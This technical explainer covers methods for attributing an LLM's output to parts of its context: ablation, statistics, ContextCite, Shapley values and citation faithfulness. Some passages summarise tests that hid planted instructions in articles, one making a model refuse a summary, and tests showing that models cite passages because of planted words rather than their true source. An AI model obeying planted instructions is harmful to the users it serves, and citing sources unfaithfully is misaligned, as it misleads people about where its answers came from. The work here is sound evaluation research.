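A leave-one-out score can also be high when removing the input would change only the wording, say from "I recommend Northgate" to "I would choose Northgate". *Regeneration* avoids this problem: the assistant writes new replies under each context, and the manager counts how many name Northgate. This takes many more runs, but it measures the decision directly. It also works with any service that accepts a prompt, whereas scoring requires a model that returns probabilities for text the user supplies.

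*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses both measures. It reports the fall in the original reply's log-probability alongside BERTScore, an embedding-based measure of how similar the regenerated reply is to the original. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* to compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without a sentence. This divergence averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If removing a review shifted probability from Harrow to the third supplier and left Northgate at 70%, the leave-one-out score for "Northgate" would be zero, but the divergence would be positive.

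A model may have used a source even if that source's leave-one-out score is low. Abbas and colleagues tested whether the score could separate claims that came from the supplied passages from claims that came from memory. Across six models, the AUROC (the chance that a claim from the passages scores higher than a claim from memory, where 0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.541 to 0.667. Removing the whole context raised the range only to between 0.619 and 0.751. They attribute the weak results partly to redundancy, since removing one passage has little effect when the model can get the same fact from another passage or from memory.

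### Measuring the noise

Before attributing a difference to the review, the manager has to know how much the results vary when nothing relevant changes. Fixing the random seed removes variation from sampling, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, but not rounding differences caused by server load.

Rounding also affects teacher-forced scores. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) ran questions through four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each time alongside 1 to 15 unrelated questions. They compared token probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. A choice between two suppliers is likely to fall in the unstable range. Scoring the original reply several times in the original context gives a noise floor, and a leave-one-out score no larger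 than that floor is not evidence of influence.

Arithmetic that does not depend on the server's load would remove this noise, but it is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server working on 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but only about 415 when one of the requests required such arithmetic. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators largely limit such arithmetic to debugging and verification.

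A server's cache can produce a difference that looks like the input's influence. Many servers store their computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect by sending requests one at a time, so that other users' traffic could not interfere. With the cache off, outputs were identical token for token, but reusing stored computations could change them even at temperature zero. If a tester sends the original prompt several times and then sends the edited one once, the server uses the cache only for the original. Turning the cache off for both prompts prevents this mismatch, and discarding the first run of each reduces it.

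The model may also change during the test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace the model behind a name without notice. Someone who runs the original prompt on Monday and the edited one on Friday could be comparing two models. Alternating between the two prompts spreads the effect of such a change across both sets of runs.

The manager can check the whole procedure by running the unchanged prompt in two batches and comparing them as if they were different conditions, since any difference between the batches is noise.

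### How many runs

Suppose the assistant recommends Northgate in 4 of 5 runs with the fourth review and in 1 of 5 with a neutral replacement. If the review made no difference, the five Northgate replies were equally likely to fall in any five of the ten runs. There are 252 ways to place them, and in 52 of these one condition gets at least four, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 0.21 is its two-sided *p-value*.

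Suppose instead that there are 20 runs each with and without the review, and Northgate appears in 14 of the runs with it and 6 of those without it. The same test then gives a p-value of about 0.026. The gap between the rates is smaller than before (40 percentage points instead of 60), but the evidence for an effect is stronger. The size of the effect is still uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 12 to 68 points.

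Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. If the true rates were 80% and 55%, the manager would need about 60 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. If they were 70% and 60%, the manager would need about 375 in each.

Testing several reviews raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of five reviews has a real effect and the tests are independent, a threshold of 0.05 gives about a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. The result of 0.026 would then not be significant, unless the manager had chosen the fourth review in advance.

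### When replies cannot be sorted into answers

Counting works when each reply names one firm. For replies such as summaries or advice, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, which needs only the text of the replies.

With 20 replies per condition, it works as follows:

1. The investigator collects 20 replies to the original prompt and 20 to the changed one.
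2. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector. Software then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of original replies (190 pairs) and of every original reply with every changed one (400 pairs).
3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities is the effect size. If the change did nothing, original replies should resemble changed ones about as much as they resemble each other.
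4. The software mixes all 40 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and recomputes the effect size. It repeats this many times. The p-value is (1 + the number of random splits with an effect at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + the number of random splits).

If 19 of 999 random splits match or exceed the real effect, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The random splits reuse the same 40 replies, so they require no further runs of the model.

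In an earlier version of *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) assumed that they could shuffle the similarities themselves. But each original reply is in 39 of the 590 pairs, so one odd reply affects 39 similarities. The later version shuffles whole replies to avoid treating the 590 related similarities as independent evidence.

In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues gave nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected medical roles such as doctor or nurse to leave the answers much the same, and roles such as comedian or child to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, and five of the eight results for other roles were significant. Smaller models did not show this pattern. For Gemma-2-9B, three of the four medical roles had a significant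 effect and none of the other roles did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. Some of the scattered significant results may also be due to chance, because the experiment involved 72 tests, and about four would give p-values below 0.05 even if no role had any effect.

The effect size means little by itself. The smallest in this experiment was 0.12, and an effect of 0.28 was not significant for one model while 0.24 was for another. It also depends on the embedding model, as four of the eight roles show:

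| Role | ada-002 | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Robot from the future | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Child | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

No medical role had a significant effect with ada-002, the OpenAI embedding model used for most of the experiments, but every medical role did with each of the other three embedding models. The child has the largest effect in every column, which fits Rauba and colleagues' claim that the relative pattern stays the same. But the robot has a larger effect than the doctor in the first column and a smaller one in the next two. The results also depend on the divergence used to compare the sets of similarities. With three of the six they tried, all the medical roles had a significant effect, and with the other three none did.

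An instruction to act as a doctor probably does change the wording of medical advice slightly, so the more sensitive embeddings may be right. A low p-value shows only that some difference is detectable. To judge whether the difference matters, an investigator can compare its effect size with that of a control edit, measured with the same embedding. Rauba and colleagues did something similar in another experiment, on heart disease advice. They changed details that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as cholesterol or diabetes, and counted how often the test detected each kind of change. Which model did best depended on how many false alarms they were willing to accept.

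Long prompts make effects harder to detect. When Rauba and colleagues varied the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect at 800 or 900. Five supplier reviews can easily exceed that length, so a negative result for one of them would be weak evidence that it had no influence. The manager also has reason to prefer counting because two replies that differ only in recommending Northgate or Harrow may have nearly identical embeddings. Comparing embeddings could therefore miss a complete reversal of the advice.

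### Whether this one reply depended on the review

The p-value of 0.026 is evidence that the fourth review changes how often the assistant recommends Northgate. The manager may still want to know whether it was needed for the one reply on the screen. As with the earlier rates of 80% and 55%, the two rates give only a range for the answer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the chance that an outcome depended on a certain event the *probability of necessity* (PN), and give the range in general form. If *p* is the rate of Northgate replies with the review and *q* the lower rate without it, the bounds are:

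(*p* − *q*) ÷ *p* ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of *p* and (1 − *q*), ÷ *p*

With rates of 70% and 30%, the lower bound is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and the upper bound is 0.7/0.7, or 100%. So it is more likely than not that the reply depended on the review. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of a disease before holding someone responsible, which corresponds to a lower bound of 50%. The review multiplies the rate by 2.3. But the manager estimated each rate from only 20 runs. True rates of 60% and 40% would also fit the results reasonably well, and the lower bound would then be 33%.

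The bounds assume *exogeneity*, or no confounding, which means that what the assistant would do with the review, and what it would do without it, must not depend on whether the review was actually there. This assumption could fail in ordinary usage records, because managers who attach bad news about Harrow may also phrase their questions in ways that favour Northgate. It holds if the manager runs an experiment in which only the review differs between conditions.

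If we also assume *monotonicity*, the probability of necessity is exactly the lower bound, 57%. Monotonicity means that including the review never turns a run that would have named Northgate into one that names another firm. This assumption is plausible for news of a fire at a competitor, but no number of separate runs can confirm it. It could fail if, in some runs, the review led the assistant to focus on how quickly Harrow recovered and recommend Harrow instead of Northgate.

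Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, get a different figure by treating the process as truly random. If nothing hidden affects the outcome, then, as in Beckers's earlier argument, the actual reply adds no information, and the probability of necessity is simply how often the assistant names another firm when the review is absent. Here that is 70%. Whether this applies depends on whether one regards the sampler as truly random. Its random numbers usually come from a program that can reproduce them, so one can also treat them as a hidden cause and hold them fixed.

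### Reusing the same random draws

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed the causal model behind this approach to ask how individual patients might have fared under a different treatment policy. The sampler that Chatzi and colleagues use is based on this causal model. The name *Gumbel-max* comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve from which the random numbers are drawn. Running the language model with and without a source, using the same random numbers both times, is called *coupling*.

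Suppose the assistant's recommendation comes down to one token, Northgate or Harrow, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Their logarithms are −0.36 and −1.20. Adding random numbers of 0.2 for Northgate and 0.9 for Harrow gives totals of −0.16 and −0.30, so the model outputs Northgate, which has the higher total. Removing the review swaps the probabilities. With the same random numbers, the totals become −1.00 and 0.54 and the model outputs Harrow, so the original recommendation depended on the review. If the random numbers are 1.5 and 0.1 instead, the model outputs Northgate with or without the review, so in that case the recommendation did not depend on it. Of all the draws that produce Northgate with the review in place, 57% produce Harrow without it.

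The figure matches the lower bound because Gumbel-max sampling satisfies monotonicity when there are two options, as Oberst and Sontag prove. Other samplers with the same probabilities need not satisfy it. One alternative lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number falls. Oberst and Sontag show that reordering the options on the line can change which one would have been picked in the imagined case. The choice of sampler is less arbitrary for language models than for patients, because a programmer wrote the language model's sampler. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a Gumbel-max sampler.

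The guarantee covers one token at a time. In a reply of several hundred tokens, a change to an early word may lead to a different argument, so monotonicity may fail for the final recommendation even if it holds at every step. Many services also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which Chatzi and colleagues note can break the guarantee. In their tests on 4,000 edited outputs, reusing the draws still kept the new text closer to the original than fresh draws did.

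Coupling also reduces the number of runs needed to compare two rates, because the randomness that both runs share cancels out. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used it to compare models on standard tests and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. In the one-token Northgate case, the variance of the difference between two runs is 0.42 if they are independent and 0.24 if they are coupled, so the manager would need about 43% fewer runs for the same precision. If 20 coupled pairs gave the same totals of 14 and 6, and all eight changes went from Northgate to another firm, a test that accounts for the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.008 instead of 0.026.

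To couple two runs on their own hardware, an investigator may only need to set the same seed for both. This works because the model generates the whole reply from the beginning in each run, so both use the first random draw for the first token. For a reply that already exists, the investigator needs the original draws or the seed that produced them. If nobody saved either, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to sample random numbers that would have produced the observed text, given the model's probabilities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered draws of this kind to generate altered versions of students' writing.

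Many sets of draws fit the same reply, so the investigator has to recover several and rerun the model with each set, leaving out the review. If the assistant names another firm in 12 of 20 reruns, the estimated chance that the reply depended on the review is 60%. If the original draws had been saved, one rerun would show whether that particular reply depended on the review.

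## Finding the responsible source among many

Leaving out one review at a time takes only six passes through the model, but it can miss the influence of two reviews that make the same point. The manager could catch every such combination by testing every subset of the reviews, which is feasible for five reviews because they have only 2⁵, or 32, subsets. Each additional source doubles the number, so a web page of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, and a computer that tested a thousand per second would need about ten billion billion years. Testing only the pairs of sentences would take 4,753 passes, and testing only the triples would take 152,096.

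Investigators therefore test a small number of subsets and estimate the effects of the rest. The current method for language models comes from ContextCite, in which Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted LIME, an older technique for explaining classifiers' decisions.

### Random removals and a linear fit

ContextCite takes a finished reply, or one statement from it, and works as follows:

1. The software splits the context into sources, usually sentences. It creates a reduced context by keeping or dropping each sentence at random, with a probability of one half, and repeats this many times. The user's question always stays in.
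2. The model computes the probability of the original statement under each reduced context, by teacher-forced scoring.
3. The software converts each probability *p* into its *logit*, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has 2.2 and 0.1 has −2.2. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a sum of effects, while logits can take any value.
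4. The software fits a formula in which the predicted logit is a base value plus one weight for each sentence present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, so most of them come out as exactly zero.
5. Each sentence's weight is its score.

Suppose the manager uses whole reviews as sources, and the fit gives a base of −2.2 and weights of 1.5 for the third review, 2.9 for the fourth and zero for the others. With all the reviews present, the logit is 2.2, so the predicted probability of "Northgate" is 0.90. It falls to 0.67 without the third review, to 0.33 without the fourth and to 0.10 without either.

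In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 random ablations. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect. Removing both lowered the logit by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, a pattern that a linear formula can represent.

Ordinary regression would need at least 99 ablations to find 98 weights and a base. LASSO needs fewer because it relies on most weights being zero. Doubling the number of sentences that matter about doubles the number of ablations required, but doubling the length of the page adds only a few, because the number grows with the logarithm of the total sentence count. To check that few sentences usually matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed each one in turn and counted those whose removal changed the statement's probability by a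 factor of at least two. This count misses any fact that appears in two places. They estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much computation as generating the reply, although the same ablations can be used for every statement in it.

### Judging the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of quality. One is the *top-k log-probability drop*, which they also used to compare ContextCite with cosine similarity. It measures how much the log-probability of the original output falls when the *k* highest-scoring sources are removed. If removing the top three sentences cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop is 2.1. A larger drop means the method picked out more important sentences.

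To compute the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), researchers draw new random subsets of the sources and add up the scores of the sources in each. They rank the subsets by these totals and again by the actual probability of the output given each subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients across three sets of tasks and two models. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose removal most lowers the response's probability, because leave-one-out tests the removal of each sentence. ContextCite's advantage over it must therefore come from the tests that remove three or five sentences together and from the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts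 the effects of removing random sets of sentences.

Neither measure tests whether a source supports the statement, or whether the model would answer differently if it generated a new response. Both also rely on deletion, which can change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. If the statement about Charlie's travels then becomes less likely, both measures count the drop as a real effect of the sentence about New York. The LDS also uses subsets that lack about half the sources, so a high score is weak evidence about the effect of removing one source from an otherwise complete context, which is usually what the manager wants to know.

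Planted instructions can be used to test a method because the right answer is largely known beforehand. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles and kept the cases in which the model followed them. For an attack on Llama 3 8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases. For Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones. Both figures are below the "more than 95%" given in the paper's main text. The results are good, but a planted instruction is usually the only text in the context that could have caused the behaviour.

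### Faster approximations

Some investigators need scores for thousands of replies and can't afford dozens of passes for each. AttriBoT, the set of techniques by Liu and colleagues, makes leave-one-out cheaper in several ways:

- When the software removes the sixtieth sentence, the computations for the first 59 are still valid and the model can reuse them. This should halve the work, and in practice made it 1.6 times faster.
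- The software can remove whole paragraphs first and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping the top two reduces 101 long passes to 11 long ones and 21 short ones. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects.
- A small model from the same family can score the large model's reply. Against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model 0.88.
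- The small model can also select the sentences for the large one to test. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept its top ten, they included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores from the large model.

Combinations of these techniques ran more than 300 times faster than leave-one-out and took a thirtieth of the time the model needed to write the reply. But Liu and colleagues judged accuracy mainly by agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores, so AttriBoT shares leave-one-out's weakness when sources repeat each other. If two copies of a fact are in different paragraphs, removing either one has no effect, and AttriBoT may discard both paragraphs before testing a single sentence. If the copies are in the same paragraph, AttriBoT will keep the paragraph but then give each copy a score of zero.

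Another option is to use signals from inside the model. As the model writes each token, components called *attention heads* assign weights to the earlier tokens, which set how much information each head takes from them. Averaging these weights over all heads takes little extra computation, but the results are unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, average attention came close to ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Gradients, which measure how sharply the output's log-probability responds to a tiny change in the numbers representing each token, did worse than ContextCite for both models. They may not predict the effect of deleting a sentence, which is a much larger change.

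AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, still uses attention weights but learns a coefficient for each head, so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effects of random ablations. In one of their examples, a model states that an American football player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the match report, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. Training took 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 passes. After that, scoring a new reply takes less than half the time of a single pass.

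In tests on two models, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear formula to each reply with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly. Training on general examples worked about as well as training on the task itself. Including its training, AT2 takes less computation than running 32 ablations per reply after about 2,000 replies. The manager has only one recommendation to explain, so direct ablations would be a better choice. AT2 also needs access to the model's internal computations, and because it learns from a linear formula, it cannot represent two sources that can replace each other.

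### Two reviews that say the same thing

Suppose the second and third reviews are identical, and the manager keeps the other three in place throughout. The assistant names Northgate with probability 0.9 if it receives either copy or both, and 0.1 if it receives neither. Removing one copy doesn't change this probability, so leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.8. Philosophers call an outcome with more than one sufficient cause *overdetermined*.

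The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, gives a different answer. The investigator adds the sources one at a time, records how much each raises the probability when it arrives, and averages the results over every possible order. Whichever copy arrives first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each copy is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4. The general formula, as Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state it, is:

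value of source *i* = sum over all sets *S* of other sources of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of sources, |*S*| is the number of sources in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the output when only the sources in *S* are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in *S* come before source *i*. The values always add up to the total effect, which is 0.8 here. Sources that play the same role get equal values, and a source that never changes the probability gets zero.

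ContextCite also gives both copies a positive score, because some of its random subsets lack one copy and some lack both. If we ignore the small LASSO penalty, each copy gets a weight of 2.2 and the base is −1.1. The formula predicts probabilities of 0.25 with neither copy, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, but the true figures are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. A manager who trusted the formula would wrongly expect removing one copy to lower the probability.

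Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the linear formula would fail when many sources carry the same information. They suggest holding back a few ablations and checking the fit on them, for example with the LDS. In this case the LDS would barely reveal the problem. It is 0.82 over the four possible combinations of the two copies, because the formula correctly ranks the subset with neither copy last. Comparing predicted and actual probabilities for single removals would reveal the error.

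The scores also don't show how the sources combine. In the table, the second and third reviews together always raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, but they do so in three different ways.

| How the two reviews combine | Probability with only one | Fall when one is removed | Shapley value of each | ContextCite weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
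| Only both together have an effect | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The Shapley values and the ContextCite weights are the same in every row. If the manager learned that one review was fake, the fall when that review is removed would show whether the recommendation still stood, but these scores would not.

Each copy's score shrinks as the number of copies grows. With five identical reviews, the Shapley value of each is 0.16. The ContextCite weight falls faster, halving with each extra copy, because a copy makes a difference only in subsets that contain none of the others. Five copies would have weights of about 0.27 each, so a fact that decided the answer could rank below several minor details because the context repeated it.

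Overdetermination can involve texts that look nothing alike. In one of the planted-instruction tests, the attackers' text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. The model refused, but the sentence ContextCite ranked first was a different one, mentioning a war protester who had set himself on fire. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the model refused to discuss this topic even without the planted text. They list the case as a failure of detection, but ContextCite may have identified the cause correctly.

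### Scores that ignore repetition

RISE, a scoring method from *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, February 2026), is designed to filter out repetition. A source's score is its *conditional mutual information* with the output, divided by the total for all sources. Conditional mutual information measures how much the source helps to predict the output once the rest of the context is known.

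Sengupta and colleagues explain the aim with an example about directions to a café. One person says to turn left, another repeats the advice and a third says something different. In their view, when the traveller turns left, the first person should get most of the credit and the second almost none. But their definition doesn't favour the person who spoke first. Their own proof shows that if two sources are exact duplicates, both score zero, just as they do with leave-one-out, because each adds nothing once the other is known.

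The experiments do not show an advantage either. On 30 prompts with overlapping passages, given to the small 2019 model GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results on both measures, including the standard deviations. On 20 other questions, the researchers measured how far each method split credit among duplicates. Lower scores are better, and attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and a removal-based method 0.73. An appendix gives RISE 0.07 for duplicated text, and the paper does not explain the difference.

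Sengupta and colleagues identify a real problem with removal tests. In an example they call representative, the removal-based method gave 92% of the credit to the user's question, 8% to one of three passages and nothing to the rest. Without the question, nothing prompts the model to write that answer, whatever the passages contain. RISE-Lite, a simplified version of their method, gave the question almost nothing and divided the credit among the passages and the system instructions. This split is hard to accept as a description of influence, since the passages alone would seldom reveal what the user asked. A simpler remedy is to keep the question in every run, as ContextCite does, and compare only the documents.

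### How often facts repeat, and what that does to the tests

Exact duplicates are a special case, but repeated facts are common. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) examined questions about long PDF documents. The questions' creators had marked where each answer could be found. For 19.5% of the test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere, often in a sentence that repeated a figure from a chart. In financial reports, the share was about half. Claude, an AI model, labelled the repeated facts. Two people who rechecked a sample of the questions confirmed the copies Claude had found but also found some it had missed, which suggests a true rate of 30% or more.

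Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the pages with grey boxes. They gave each model six pages, including at least one copy of the fact, and counted how many of its correct answers stayed correct when they covered only the marked location and when they covered every location they knew of.

| Model | Correct answers before masking | Still correct, marked location masked | Still correct, all locations masked | Correct with one masked, wrong with all masked |
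|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

The last column is the share of answers that depended on the fact even though masking one location suggested they did not. Masking random boxes of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so losing text alone does not explain the result. The samples are small, and the researchers chose inputs that contained a copy, so the percentages do not apply to documents in general. Some answers stayed the same even under full masking because the value was still legible in a picture or logo.

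As the case of the two reviews suggests, ContextCite divided the credit among the copies. With 128 ablations, the block of text at the marked location ranked 13th on average when the fact was repeated, compared with about 3rd when it was not. Repetition also reduced the block's score to about a third, although all the copies together scored about as much as a single block did for an unrepeated fact. An investigator who looks only at the top three or five sources could therefore miss a repeated fact entirely.

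Repetition may also affect the benchmarks used to compare attribution methods. DocAttriBench builds its answer key by masking each element of a page, keeping the one whose removal makes the answer least likely, and filtering out ambiguous cases. Among the questions that Yuan and colleagues labelled, the benchmark includes 78 of the 115 whose evidence had no copy (68%) and 11 of the 30 whose evidence had one (37%). Yuan and colleagues did not have the filtering records, so they can't show that the filter caused the gap, but it appeared for every type of evidence. If masking did remove these questions, methods that mask one location at a time are being tested mostly on the cases that suit them.

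### Removing groups and dividing credit

The manager can quickly check for redundancy by removing all five reviews together, then each one alone. If removing all five makes the assistant much less likely to name Northgate, but removing any single one has no effect, at least two of them can replace each other. If removing all five has no effect either, the assistant did not need the reviews, perhaps because it already knew the firm.

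Next, the manager could remove a fact instead of a document by deleting every mention of Northgate's punctuality from all five reviews, and nothing else, then running the assistant again. A fall in the rate would show that the recommendation depended on the praise, whoever wrote it. The manager could then restore only the third review's praise to find out whether it would have been enough by itself.

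Masking every mention of a fact requires finding them all first, and comparing texts helps. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, searched the document for passages with matching words or numbers, and had the model check whether each passage stated the same fact. In three models, masking the passages it accepted reduced the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. That is 78% of the reduction they achieved by masking all the copies on their own list. Masking every passage that contained a matching number or name removed more answers, but it covered three times the area, and only 27% of the extra passages were real copies. With so much other text missing, a changed answer is weaker evidence about the fact. An incomplete search can make the fact seem irrelevant, because one overlooked copy can keep the answer unchanged.

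Shapley values are suited to dividing credit, for example to share a payment among the people whose reviews the assistant used. Five reviews require 32 contexts, and so 32 scoring passes, or 640 replies if the manager generates 20 for each. For longer lists, investigators estimate the values from a sample of orders or subsets. Kernel SHAP does this with a linear fit like ContextCite's but gives more weight to subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite's equal weighting found sentences with larger effects, especially when there were few ablations. That makes it better for locating important sentences, although its scores don't add up to the total effect as Shapley values do.

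Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns in systems where several AI agents work together. A language model reads the record of one run and maps which agent's contribution supported which part of the result, and software computes Shapley-style values from the map. With three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every combination, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.81. The map still depends on the language model's judgement, and Jiang and colleagues note that identifying alternative sources requires removing them together.

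A Shapley value averages a source's effect over contexts, most of which never existed, so a value of 0.4 does not mean that removing the review would lower the probability by 0.4. The value also depends on what else is in the context. If one of two reviewers with identical praise posts the same review again, that reviewer's share of the combined 0.8 rises from a half to two thirds, although the repeat adds no new information. Treating all copies of a fact as one source prevents this, but someone must then decide how to divide the credit among the people who supplied the fact.

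None of these tests can show which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the same fact appears in two places, masking either or both gives the same results whichever one the model used. By removing text, the manager can establish that the praise for punctuality mattered and that either review would have been enough, but not whether the model used the third review.

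## Telling use of the input from what the model already knew

Suppose the second reviewer mentions that Northgate opened in 1987, and the assistant's reply gives the same year. If the model also learned the date in training, the year could have come from either source. Comparing the texts can't show which, because the reply matches the review perfectly in both cases. Removing the review changes little, since the model can still supply the date from parametric memory, which the manager can't delete.

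Most research on this problem concerns citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" The model receives one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If it answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the citation is correct, but it is faithful only if that document influenced the answer.

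### Moving a citation with a few planted words

A faithful citation should not switch to another document just because irrelevant words were added there. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered each question from five Wikipedia passages, with citations. The researchers then copied a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. When the altered passage was random, 12% of the new answers that repeated the phrase cited that passage. The share was 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

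The paper summarises this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is the share of cases in which planted words attracted a citation, in a test designed to produce such citations. It is not an estimate of how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalized.

The experiment also lacked a control for how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They planted four consecutive words from the model's own sentence in a passage. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the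 summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the context.

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the four planted words restores the original prompt and greedy decoding then reproduces the original answer. The planted words moved 14.0% and 14.8% of citations on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third set, and 2.9% on questions about web text. Other passages were already cited elsewhere in the model's original answer. After the planting, the model cited 79% to 90% of these on a loose count that accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, but it had cited all of them before, so that figure does not show that the planted words had any effect.

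Part of the gap between 57% and 14% comes from which answers were counted. Wallat and colleagues left out answers that did not repeat the phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan kept them. But on the question collection both teams used, even Khan and Bhuyan's loose count gives only 17.8%. If about 60% of answers repeated the phrase, leaving out the rest could raise that to 30% at most. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models and the citation format. Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original one. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the right one.

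They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Its main limitation is that the agents had learned to run their own searches but were tested on answering from five fixed passages.

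A change in the citation shows that the model chose it partly by matching words. It does not show that the answer came from memory, since the model may well have read the article about Ledger both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model might cite the second passage because it was told to answer from the passages and that one does contain the planted words.

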